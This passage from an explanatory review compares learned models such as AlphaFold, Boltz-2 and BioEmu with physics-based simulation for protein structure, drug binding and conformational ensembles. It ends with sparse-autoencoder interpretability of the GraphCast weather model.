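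By contrast, the network contains no formula for the energy of a protein. Jumper and colleagues point out that it builds hydrogen bonds, the weak bonds that hold helices and sheets together, without any term that favors them. Late in training, they add a penalty for impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms, but the network's output can still contain these errors.

AlphaFold uses an energy calculation only after the network has predicted a structure. It then adjusts the atoms by gradient descent on the energy from Amber99sb, a force field of the kind used to simulate folding, to remove the remaining stereochemical violations. This relaxation doesn't improve the structure's accuracy on GDT_TS.

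AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, released up to April 2018. Laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins by the time of the paper. DeepMind also used a first version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences with no known structure, and kept the confident predictions. It then trained the final network from scratch on a mixture in which three-quarters of the examples were predictions, which improved accuracy considerably. AlphaFold 2 therefore learned partly from the output of an earlier AlphaFold, but not from a simulation code.

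During training, the developers also hid or changed some residues in the aligned sequences and had the network restore them. To do this well, a network has to learn how positions vary together. Earlier methods needed a statistical formula, chosen in advance by researchers, to capture this.

AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when a typical position in the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 helps little. When Jumper and colleagues left out two large databases of sequences, many of them from microbes never grown in a laboratory, the mean score on CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points. Most predictions barely changed, but a few lost more than 20 points.

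### The result at CASP14

AlphaFold 2 achieved a median GDT_TS of 92.4, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å over the best-fitting 95% of residues, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å, respectively. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

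The lead was largest on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on these, which means that most details were right, while the second-best models scored below 60. On a receptor from the membrane of a single-celled organism, AlphaFold 2 scored around 80 and the next groups around 55. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, remarked that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". The assessors didn't yet know whose group it was, because entrants compete under code numbers.

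The best prediction scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the CASP14 targets, and other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the experiments. Crystals, for example, press neighbouring copies of a protein together, which can bend parts of the chain. An assessor examined 105 residues in regions where the best models differed from the crystal structure and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring copy. One low-scoring target was a piece of a bacterial flagellum in which 52 chains interlock, and entrants weren't told about the other chains.

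AlphaFold's accuracy largely carried over to ordinary use. On 3,144 newer chains without a close relative in the training data, its median backbone error was 1.46 Å. That is higher than at CASP14, probably because the test used whole chains. A protein often consists of several compact units, called domains, which CASP mostly scores separately. When the whole chain is scored, a predicted structure can score badly even if every domain is perfect, because the domains may be at the wrong angle to each other.

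### What physics scored in the same contest

The clearest result for a physics-based entrant comes from UNRES. This force field reduces each residue to two interacting points, which makes simulation much faster than modeling every atom. For CASP14, its developers ran 48 linked simulations per protein at 12 temperatures, each covering about a tenth of a millisecond. Simulating a protein of up to 200 residues took up to a day on 576 processor cores.

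Antoniak, Biskupek and colleagues, in *Modeling protein structures with the coarse-grained UNRES force field*, report results for three versions of the entry. The version without predicted contacts or templates averaged a GDT_TS of 29.2. Adding predicted contacts between residues raised the average to 39.3, and adding fragments on which other groups' server models agreed raised it to 56.4. All three versions used the same force field, so the extra information nearly doubled the score.

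Even the version with the lowest of these scores didn't rely on physics alone. It again used PSIPRED's predictions of helices and sheets, and most of its simulations started from structures that other groups' servers had predicted. The good servers that year scored far above 29, so the simulations probably drifted away from more accurate starting structures. Raval and colleagues had seen the same drift in all-atom simulations of CASP proteins.

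The gap widened with protein length. Antoniak and colleagues found that the scores of the first two versions fell with the square root of the chain's length, so a protein four times as long gets half the score. AlphaFold 2's scores fell with length to the power of only 0.11, so the same increase in length lowers its score by about 14%. Antoniak and colleagues suggest that evolutionary information links distant parts of the chain and so corrects errors in the force field.

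After CASP14, CASP also dropped its refinement category, an experiment in combining the two approaches. The organisers had introduced it in 2008 because they thought that methods based on known structures would reach a limit, and that only physics could take a model the rest of the way to atomic accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues now consider that assumption incorrect. Only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average, and none brought a model close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

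### How far to trust a single prediction

A weather forecaster learns within days whether a forecast was right, but a biologist who uses a predicted structure may never see an experimental one. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that before AlphaFold 2, experiments covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins. The paper extended coverage to nearly all human proteins, but for most of those predictions, the network's own estimate is the only guide to accuracy.

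AlphaFold 2 gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It predicts how well the distances from that residue to its neighbours would match experiment. On 10,795 chains from after the training period, the best straight-line fit was

actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 would therefore have an actual score of about 88.6 on average, so the estimate has almost no overall bias. Individual chains can still score well above or below the average for their pLDDT, because the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.76.

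The pLDDT score lets a user rely on one part of a structure and disregard another. A chemist designing a drug could use a model with a low-scoring tail if the pocket where the drug binds has a high score. But pLDDT estimates only local accuracy. Two domains can each score 95 while the angle between them is wrong, so AlphaFold also estimates the accuracy of the overall arrangement.

CASP's organisers consider a model without a reliable accuracy estimate to be of "very limited value". Estimates are most reliable for single proteins. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores into probabilities for the surfaces where two proteins meet. The method fits a curve to cases with known answers, and the curve never falls as the score rises. If 30 of 100 known cases with scores near 0.6 were good enough, a score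 of 0.6 becomes a 30% chance of being good enough. The same approach can correct a weather ensemble that forecasts rain too often.

### CASP15 to CASP17

By 2022 most of the field had adopted AlphaFold 2. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found no stand-out group, and most of the best-scoring entrants used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Many improved their predictions by collecting more related sequences or trying different alignments. The round's greatest progress was in predicting complexes, which are several proteins bound together.

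*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in the 2024 CASP16 round missed no fold in any target, and calls single-domain prediction nearly solved. AlphaFold 3 came out during that round and improved little on AlphaFold 2 for proteins. On 12 single-chain targets, *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports average scores of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2, 83.0 for DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 server and 83.8 for the team's own copy of AlphaFold 3. Always picking the best of its five candidates would have raised that copy's average to 87.0, so some of the remaining error came from poor ranking.

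AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate structures. The AlphaFold 3 server came 23rd of 110 groups in the organisers' ranking, CASP's *TS Analysis*. The groups above it typically combined or selected from the output of such networks.

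UNRES came 76th. This ranking adds up how far each group's entries beat the average entry on the same target, so it doesn't show how accurate the structures were. It also penalises groups for skipping targets, and UNRES entered 53 of 74. The ranking therefore can't replace the CASP14 figures as a measure of what a force field achieves, especially since it doesn't separate physics from borrowed information.

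CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a "performance plateau" at CASP16 and focuses the 2026 round on tasks where learned models do poorly, including antibodies bound to their targets, proteins with few known relatives, proteins that take several shapes, and RNA. At CASP16, learned models of RNA and DNA were usually no better than older approaches, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known. Learned models' success with proteins may therefore depend on the large archive of protein structures and sequences.

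The first results from CASP17 came out at the end of November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and for immune complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines, evaluates the candidate structures and picks one. The report's information came from the supercomputer centre and covers only rankings, so it gives little evidence of how much accuracy improved and none about physics-based entrants.

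### Proteins bound to drug molecules

Unlike its predecessor, AlphaFold 3 can predict structures that include DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It places the atoms with a diffusion model, the kind of network that GenCast uses to make weather maps. Because it can predict how a drug binds to a protein, it competes with docking programs, which chemists have long used for that purpose.

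A docking program such as AutoDock Vina starts from a known protein structure, tries many positions and shapes of the drug in the pocket where it might bind, and scores each one. Vina's score improves with close fits, hydrogen bonds and contact between oily groups, and worsens when atoms overlap. Each term is readable, but Vina's developers fitted the weights to data on known complexes. The formula is therefore physics-inspired, more like Rosetta's mixed score than a pure force field.

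The usual test is PoseBusters, a set of several hundred protein–drug structures that laboratories released from 2021 onwards. A prediction succeeds if it places the drug within 2 Å RMSD of its experimental position. In 2024 AlphaFold 3's developers reported success on roughly three-quarters of the set, versus roughly half for Vina.

The two programs started from different information. Vina received the protein's experimental structure from the same complex it had to predict, with the drug removed, so the pocket already had the right shape for that drug. AlphaFold 3 received only the protein's sequence and the drug's chemical structure, and had to predict the pocket as well. For a protein with no known structure, Vina would need a predicted one and would probably do worse, so the test understates AlphaFold 3's practical advantage for such proteins.

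AlphaFold 3 also has the advantage of having trained on the many complexes in the Protein Data Bank, some of which resemble those in the test, whereas Vina has too few adjustable constants to memorise a complex. CASP's organisers report that learned models often fell short of experimental accuracy on drug-like molecules at CASP16, particularly when little similar data existed. A high PoseBusters score is therefore weaker evidence of a learned model's accuracy on a new kind of drug or protein.

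Other groups have built open counterparts to AlphaFold 3, partly because DeepMind restricts access to it. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, scientists can download its parameters only for certain non-commercial uses, at DeepMind's discretion. Drug companies fund one alternative, OpenFold, so that they don't have to depend on Google. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* also lists the Boltz and Chai families. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a research organisation, released ESMFold2 along with 1.1 billion predicted structures, and called the package a "world model of protein biology". ESMFold2 isn't a readable world model, because its knowledge of proteins is in the parameters of a network trained on about 2.8 billion sequences.

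The open models scored lower in a newer test, reported by Inc. Russia, on 1,056 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules. OpenFold3 made highly accurate predictions for about a third of them, and Boltz-2 for about 40%. After further training on 20,167 confidential structures from five drug companies, OpenFold3 succeeded on more than half. The study hasn't been peer-reviewed. Its test structures also differ from those in PoseBusters, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the improvement after further training fits the view that a shortage of examples limits these models. One participant estimated that the public archive has only about 10,000 structures with drug-like molecules.

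### A different gap from the one in weather

GraphCast beat HRES, a physics-based code that already gave good forecasts. UNRES, by contrast, averaged 29 at CASP14, well below the score of 50 at which a structure usually has the right fold, so a biologist who had only UNRES could not have relied on its structure for a typical protein.

Extra computation would also help less with proteins than with weather. A finer grid generally improves a weather code, so one can ask how much more computing it would need to match a learned model. *Origin of Correlations between Local Conformational States of Consecutive Amino Acid Residues*, by researchers who work on physics-based methods, attributes the difficulty of physics-based protein prediction to both inaccurate force fields and the size of the molecules, and faster computers help only with size.

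The gap between 29 and 92 still isn't a clean measure of how much accuracy is lost by using physics-based rules, because AlphaFold 2 had related sequences and about 100,000 known structures to learn from, and most of that information is not in a force field. AlphaFold 2's lead over the next best group, 0.96 Å against 2.8 Å, doesn't measure that loss either, since the other leading groups at CASP14 also used neural networks trained on known structures.

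## Has AlphaFold learned physics, and where does molecular simulation still do better?

AlphaFold 2 contains no formula for a protein's energy, but it may have learned something that works like one from about 100,000 known structures. A pattern learned from examples may fail on a new kind of protein, where a law of physics would still apply. According to *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, some researchers think AlphaFold combines coevolution with a learned energy function, while others think it matches sequences to structures by sophisticated pattern recognition. High scores on ordinary proteins fit both views, so researchers have looked for cases where the two views imply different results.

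### Ranking structures without related sequences

A program that predicts structure from energy has to judge which shapes have low energy and find the lowest one among an enormous number. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 uses coevolution among related sequences only for the search. On this view, the related sequences lead it to roughly the right shape, and the later stages of the network move the structure downhill on a learned energy surface. If so, AlphaFold should recognise a good structure supplied to it, even without related sequences.

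They tested this with decoys, which are computer-made candidate structures of varying quality. AlphaFold can take known structures as templates, so they gave it the target's sequence, no related sequences, and a decoy in place of a template. They blanked out the decoy's own sequence and removed most of its side-chain atoms, which could have revealed which protein it came from. Each decoy then received a score:

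score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output)

Here pLDDT and pTM are AlphaFold's estimates of the local and overall accuracy of its output, and TM measures how similar that output is to the decoy. All three range from 0 to 1. The formula needs TM because AlphaFold's confidence applies to its output, which may differ from the decoy. With a pLDDT of 0.9 and a pTM of 0.8, a decoy scores 0.68 if the output matches it closely (TM of 0.95) and 0.36 if the output matches it poorly (TM of 0.5).

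The main test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The ranking by AlphaFold's score had an average correlation of 0.925 with the ranking by true quality, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy score. AlphaFold's own predictions without templates or related sequences had an average TM of only 0.408, so it could recognise good structures that it could not find itself.

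AlphaFold may have been trained on many of those 133 proteins, so a second test, on proteins from the CASP14 contest, is more convincing. AlphaFold's training data predate CASP14, and its score still beat every ranking method entered in the contest. Roney and Ovchinnikov also used one copy of AlphaFold to propose structures and another to judge them, adjusting the first copy's input by gradient ascent. This improved the prediction considerably for 50 of 123 proteins, although the search sometimes got stuck on a poor structure.

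This is good evidence that AlphaFold has learned general rules about which structures suit which sequences, but weaker evidence that those rules are physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, to mean any function that has its best value near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape. Such a function could reject a decoy with oily side chains on its surface without representing the forces that normally keep them inside.

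### The route to the folded shape

A real protein chain folds in a particular order, and a network that had learned the forces might build its structure in a similar order. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested eight programs on 170 proteins whose folding had been measured in the laboratory, 90 that fold in a single step and 80 that pass through a partly folded intermediate. The team modified seven of the programs to record the structure at each stage of the calculation, and DeepMind supplied one such record per protein for AlphaFold 2.

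Each program's score was how often it would correctly tell a random single-step protein from a random multi-step one, where guessing gives 0.5. RoseTTAFold, a network similar to AlphaFold, did best at 0.67, but chain length alone scored 0.74. AlphaFold produced only one series per protein, which gave a yes-or-no answer that was right about 61% of the time, compared with 66% for chain length. The series also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with folding speed, and roughly a third of AlphaFold's intermediate structures contained overlapping atoms.

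AlphaFold evidently doesn't simulate folding, but the test shows little about whether it has an energy function. Rosetta searches with an explicit energy score, and it did worse than RoseTTAFold, at 0.56. A program can judge the final shape well and still reach it by a route that no real chain takes. Nothing in AlphaFold's training rewarded a realistic route. Even full simulations are unreliable on folding routes, as force fields disagreed over villin. Outeiral and colleagues add that laboratory studies sometimes conflict on how a protein folds.

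### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two different shapes. The tail of the bacterial protein RfaH is a bundle of helices, but it refolds into a sheet when the protein binds to RNA polymerase and a particular stretch of DNA. An accurate energy function should give low energies to both shapes.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues assembled 92 proteins with two known folds, all probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. They made more than 280,000 predictions with AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and two methods that alter the aligned sequences to produce other shapes. AlphaFold 2 with its usual settings found both folds for 11 proteins, and AlphaFold 3 found both for seven. AF-cluster, the more successful of the two methods that alter the sequences, found both for 18. All the methods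 together found both for 32, or 35%.

They then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data. These predictions succeeded for only one protein, the one most closely related to the *E. coli* version of RfaH, which the network had probably trained on.

The confidence scores didn't help find the right structures. About 30% of AF-cluster's structures matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70% of its highest-ranked structures. Chakravarty and colleagues also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to the two true folds of each protein. It picked the more stable one half the time, no better than chance.

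The strongest sign that the network memorized structures comes from the tail of the protein RfaH. On its own, the tail folds into a sheet. But when the network was given only the tail's sequence, with no related sequences, all 25 of its predictions were helices. The tail is a helix in the full protein, whose structure was probably in the training data.

A lack of clues in the related sequences can explain only some of the failures. Under Roney and Ovchinnikov's theory, AlphaFold can't find a second fold if those sequences contain no clue to it. But an earlier study had found coevolution signals for both folds in 56 of the proteins, and AlphaFold 2 still missed one of the folds in 35 of them.

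A better defence is that the two tests require different precision. If a protein spends 90% of its time in one fold and 10% in the other, their free energies differ by only 0.59 × ln 9, or 1.3 kcal/mol. The energy gap between a bad decoy and the true structure can be much larger. AlphaFold may therefore have a rough energy function that rejects wrong structures but is too imprecise to rank two correct ones. This wouldn't explain the RfaH tail, where memorization seems more likely.

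In the preprint *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) tested CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers had trained on fewer structures. They used eight fold-switching proteins to see whether CFold could predict alternative folds that were not in its training set. The journal version narrows the claim in its title to *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*.

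Simulation can do better on individual proteins. For PimA, an enzyme from the tuberculosis bacterium, artificially accelerated molecular dynamics found two stable folds and two intermediates, consistent with laboratory measurements. Of the roughly 1,400 structures AF-cluster produced, about 47% resembled one stable fold, 0.2% resembled the other, and none resembled either intermediate. But *Fold-switching proteins*, a 2025 review, points out that simulating a switch takes too much computation unless researchers already know both folds. Biologists therefore can't use simulation to search thousands of proteins for new switches.

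### Binding sites that no longer fit the drug

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, four networks that predict the structure of a protein together with the molecule bound to it. Their first example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues in CDK2's binding pocket hold it in place.

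The team made three versions of the protein, replacing all 11 residues that touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain, with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket, or with residues of opposite character. All four networks kept ATP in much the same position in the glycine version and in the original pocket in the version with opposite residues. With phenylalanine, some networks moved the ATP a little, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the pocket. Several predictions contained overlapping atoms.

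The networks' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the test on a complex outside that data, MEK1 with a drug. Three of the four networks again kept the drug close to its original position, so memorizing the CDK2 structure doesn't fully explain the failure.

A larger test used AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. For each kind of change, AlphaFold 3 kept the bound molecule in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered complexes and still put it in that position in 42% to 52% of the altered ones. It often responded to the changes, but not reliably.

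To check the predictions, Masters and colleagues ran physics-based simulations of the CDK2 variants. They used an artificial force to push ATP in and out of the pocket, then corrected for that force to calculate how often ATP would be bound. It was bound 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% with glycine and 0% in the other two versions. Leaving ATP in the pocket was therefore a defensible prediction only for the glycine version.

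The simulations also cast doubt on one apparent success. In another experiment, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, which should gradually weaken its binding to a protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first methyl group, and they counted that as the expected response. But in their simulation the glucose was still bound 81% of the time after the first methyl group, and the share fell to 6% only after the second.

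The networks behave this way because they depend heavily on related sequences and templates, and a database search for the altered protein returns almost the same ones as for the original. They also learn from complexes that formed, so they get few examples of a molecule failing to bind. They must place the molecule somewhere even if it doesn't bind, and can indicate this only with a low confidence score, which they often didn't give.

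A test with 11 simultaneous mutations is artificial, and no laboratory checked that ATP fails to bind the altered proteins. The simulations also depend on a force field with its own errors. But ATP almost certainly cannot bind after the largest changes, because bulky side chains fill the pocket. The result matters for drug design because bacteria and tumours often become resistant through mutations in the binding site, although these usually change only one or two residues.

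### How tightly a drug binds

A drug also has to bind tightly enough to work. Chemists measure this with the dissociation constant, *K*d, which is the concentration of free drug at which half the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. A lower value means tighter binding. The constant depends exponentially on the free energy of binding, so an error in that energy multiplies the constant:

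predicted *K*d / true *K*d = e^(error/*RT*)

At room temperature *RT* is 0.59 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted constant by a factor of e^(1/0.59), or about 5.4. A drug with a true constant of 10 nanomolar would appear to have a constant of 54 nanomolar, or about 2 nanomolar if the error went the other way. Chemists improving a drug often choose between variants that differ by less than fivefold.

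The most accurate simulations usually compare two similar drugs, A and B, which is easier than calculating the binding of either from scratch. The program runs molecular dynamics with A and calculates, for each snapshot, how much the energy would change if A became B on the spot. If this change is Δ*U*, the free energy of turning A into B is

Δ*G* = −*RT* ln(average of e^(−Δ*U*/*RT*))

Suppose Δ*U* is 0 in half the snapshots and 2 kcal/mol in the other half. The exponentials are 1 and 0.034, their average is 0.517, and Δ*G* is about 0.4 kcal/mol. This is lower than the plain average of 1 kcal/mol because the formula gives more weight to the arrangements that suit B, where B would spend most of its time. If A and B differ too much, hardly any snapshot of A suits B, so the program goes through a series of mixtures, such as 90% A and 10% B, and adds up the free energy changes between them.

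The simulation turns drug A into drug B once in water and once in the protein. If the change takes 5.0 kcal/mol in water and 3.6 in the protein, B binds more strongly by 1.4 kcal/mol, or about ten times as tightly. Errors that affect both calculations equally cancel out. Chemists call this method free-energy perturbation. An "absolute" version makes the whole drug disappear instead of turning it into another, so it can compare unrelated molecules, but it generally needs more computation.

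### Boltz-2 and its independent tests

Boltz-2 is an open model from researchers at MIT, the drug company Recursion and elsewhere. It first predicts the structure of the protein bound to the drug, much as AlphaFold 3 does, and a second network then estimates binding strength from that structure. The second network's training data included about 1.2 million laboratory measurements. In *Boltz-2*, Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) say they believe it is the first learned model to approach the accuracy of free-energy perturbation, and report that it runs more than 1,000 times faster.

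On four well-studied proteins, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with measured binding strength (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). It did better than every physical method that needs little computing and came close to the best free-energy simulations. The developers removed proteins from the binding-strength training data if they shared 90% or more of their sequence with a test protein. This is a loose filter, since a protein sharing 85% of its sequence with a test protein usually has a very similar binding site.

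Boltz-2 also beat all entrants in CASP16's contest on binding strength, which used 140 measurements on two proteins. *STORM* (2026) presents a later model that predicts binding without using any structure, and lists both proteins as targets that had appeared in that model's training data. Boltz-2 was trained on large public databases that may have included them too. STORM beat five other structure-free models in all 20 comparisons, 18 of them significantly, but those results don't show how it compares with simulation.

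Passaro and colleagues report a harder test of Boltz-2 on eight of Recursion's private projects. Its correlation was above 0.55 on three, and its accuracy was limited on the other five. They note that the performance of free-energy perturbation also varies a lot between types of protein.

Tests by other groups point in different directions, depending on how familiar the target is:

- *ToolMol* (2026) used 32 known compounds for c-MET, a common cancer target. Boltz-2's results had an *r*² of 0.42 with absolute free-energy calculations, compared with 0.09 for the docking program AutoDock, and took almost 1,000 times less computation than those calculations. The comparison was with simulations, not with laboratory measurements.
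- *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes a test on ten varied proteins, in which Boltz-2 barely beat commercial docking programs. On "molecular glues", small molecules that stick two proteins together, it did worse than free-energy perturbation, and its predictions had no correlation or a negative one for four of six targets. Such molecules are probably rare in its training data.

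That paper also reports an argument that Boltz-2 has learned physics. A researcher named Chen found an incorrect measurement in its training data that Boltz-2's prediction didn't repeat. But a model fitted to over a million measurements often won't reproduce a single wrong one, because measurements of similar compounds keep its prediction closer to the correct value. The same paper reports that Boltz-2 hardly responds to mutations in the binding site, which fits Masters and colleagues' results better.

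The largest independent test came in July 2026, when Wan, Zhang and colleagues (*Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*) ran Boltz-2 on 16,780 compounds for the main protease of the COVID-19 virus and 21,702 for tankyrase 2, a cancer target. They compared the results with those from ESMACS, their own simulation method. ESMACS runs many short molecular dynamics simulations of each complex and estimates the binding energy from snapshots, treating water as a continuous medium. It takes much less computation than free-energy perturbation but is less exact.

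The correlation between Boltz-2 and ESMACS was 0.24 for the protease and 0.45 for tankyrase 2, but close to zero among Boltz-2's top 100 compounds for each protein. About 30 of the 100 predicted structures for each protein also implied the wrong number of hydrogen atoms in the compound, for example by turning a saturated ring into an aromatic one.

Wan and colleagues conclude that Boltz-2 lacks the precision to pick out the best drug candidates, but their evidence is weaker than it appears. Boltz-2's estimates for each top 100 lay within 1 kcal/mol of one another, so even a good model with normal errors would have shown little correlation. Most of the compounds also came from a program that had designed them to score well on ESMACS. ESMACS was itself a poor benchmark, because its estimates for 1,137 tankyrase 2 compounds had a correlation of only 0.23 with laboratory measurements, compared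 with 0.77 for Boltz-2.

Boltz-2's figure should be discounted because its training data included the compounds whose measurements were public before June 2023. On the protease, which had only 59 measured compounds, Boltz-2 showed a weak correlation and ESMACS showed none.

Drug companies use Boltz-2 anyway because it is much faster. It took about 77 seconds per compound on one graphics chip. The more careful version of ESMACS needed 25 simulations per compound, each taking up to 112 minutes on a chip, so it used roughly 2,000 times as much chip time, though on different hardware. A company can therefore screen a large library with Boltz-2 and use free-energy perturbation only on the few dozen compounds that remain. If the target is unfamiliar, however, Boltz-2 may discard the best compounds before they are simulated.

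### The range of shapes a protein takes

Proteins move, and a drug may bind to a pocket that is open only part of the time. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* notes that deep-learning models tend to predict one dominant shape and are poor at predicting ensembles, which include every shape a protein takes and how often it takes each one. Molecular dynamics can produce an ensemble, but each snapshot closely resembles the one before, so a simulation may need billions of steps to reach a different shape.

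BioEmu is a learned model for this task from Microsoft Research, published in *Science* by Lewis, Hempel and colleagues in 2025. Like GenCast, it is a diffusion model, and each run produces a complete structure independent of the previous one. The share of samples in each shape gives the difference in free energy between shapes. If 100 of 1,000 samples have a pocket open, the open shape is higher in free energy by 0.59 × ln(900/100), or 1.3 kcal/mol.

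According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, BioEmu generates thousands of samples per hour on one graphics chip and finds hidden pockets, partial unfolding and movements of whole domains. Han, Wu and Zhao, in their commentary *BioEmu*, consider the model promising for early drug development.

BioEmu's developers report that it predicts differences in free energy between stable shapes of the same protein with an accuracy of about 1 kcal/mol, judged against millisecond-long simulations. They report the same accuracy for the effect of single mutations on a protein's stability, judged against laboratory measurements. These results don't cover how tightly drugs bind, the total free energy of folding, or how fast a protein changes shape, and the developers warn that the model may do worse on proteins unlike its training data.

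An error of 1 kcal/mol is small for a simulation but large for some uses. If BioEmu estimates that a pocket is open 10% of the time, the true figure could be from 2% to 38% with that error. Molecular dynamics can also show how long a pocket stays open and what has to move first, because its snapshots follow one another in time. BioEmu's samples are independent and have no order, so greater accuracy alone would not let it show either.

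BioEmu also depends on simulation. Its developers trained it on experimental measurements of stability and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, about 25 times as much as in the study of 12 fast-folding proteins. It is therefore partly an emulator, as the learned weather models are because they are trained on ERA5. Boltz-2 depends on simulation less, though its structural training data include three public collections of molecular dynamics. On simulations that Boltz-2's developers had held out of training, Boltz-2 was more accurate than BioEmu at predicting how much each residue moves, while BioEmu came closer to the full variety of shapes.

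Observations regularly correct the forecasts used to make ERA5, but nothing corrects a molecular dynamics run after it starts. If the force field favours the wrong shape, as happened in most of Raval and colleagues' long runs, the error enters the training data. BioEmu's stability measurements can offset some of these errors, but they show how stable a protein is, not which shapes it takes. A better force field would help BioEmu only after someone had rerun the simulations, which total 200 milliseconds and take about 100 trillion steps.

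## What can people inspect in the learned models?

Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert who has advised the National Hurricane Center, calls DeepMind's hurricane model the best-performing computer model he has seen. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* he also calls such models a "black box", because forecasters don't know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, whose early figures for 2025 had favoured the model, says not knowing makes forecasters a little uncomfortable, "because we like to know why you're getting the right answer".

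Nobody can trace every step of a physics-based code or a learned network, but the code's routines and constants have names, while the network's numbers don't. GraphCast's mesh has 40,962 nodes, each holding 512 numbers. The network updates these numbers in 16 rounds for every six hours of forecast, which produces about 336 million values. Anyone can download GraphCast and print the values, but it is hard to find out what they represent.

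### Splitting a network's activity into features

One approach is to check whether each of a node's 512 numbers responds to one kind of weather. This mostly fails because networks use the same number for unrelated things. Suppose a node held only two numbers, and the network represented sea ice by the direction (1, 0), desert heat by (0, 1) and a cyclone by (0.6, 0.8). The first number would be high for both sea ice and cyclones. A node with the values (3, 4) could represent sea ice at strength 3 plus desert heat at strength 4, or only a cyclone at strength 5.

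A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that looks for such directions and prefers short descriptions, so here it would choose the cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained one on GraphCast's internal states after the eighth round, using four decades of ERA5 weather. It rewrites the 512 numbers at a node, **v**, as a sum:

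**v** ≈ **b** + α₁**w**₁ + α₂**w**₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆**w**₄₀₉₆

Each **w** is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and its α measures how active that feature is at the node. The constant **b** is the same everywhere. The autoencoder keeps the 32 largest α at each node and sets the others to zero. Gradient descent adjusts the directions until the sum comes close to **v**. The autoencoder receives no labels, so people have to work out what a feature stands for, usually by mapping where and when it is active.

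Some of GraphCast's features follow familiar weather patterns, such as atmospheric rivers, the rain belt near the equator and the heating of deserts. One is active in tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. MacMillan and Ouellette scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged nodes that lie in a cyclone with the share of cyclone nodes that the feature flags. Its F1 was 0.48, where 1 is perfect, while the best single number among the 512 scored 0.01. Cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, so 0.48 is far better than chance, but the feature still makes many mistakes.

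Two other features follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from other data, but acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. GraphCast does receive the time of year, so a feature for polar winter cold might also follow the ice edge. To check their method, they trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and seasonal rhythms, which are in the input, but mostly stayed on particular regions instead of following the weather.

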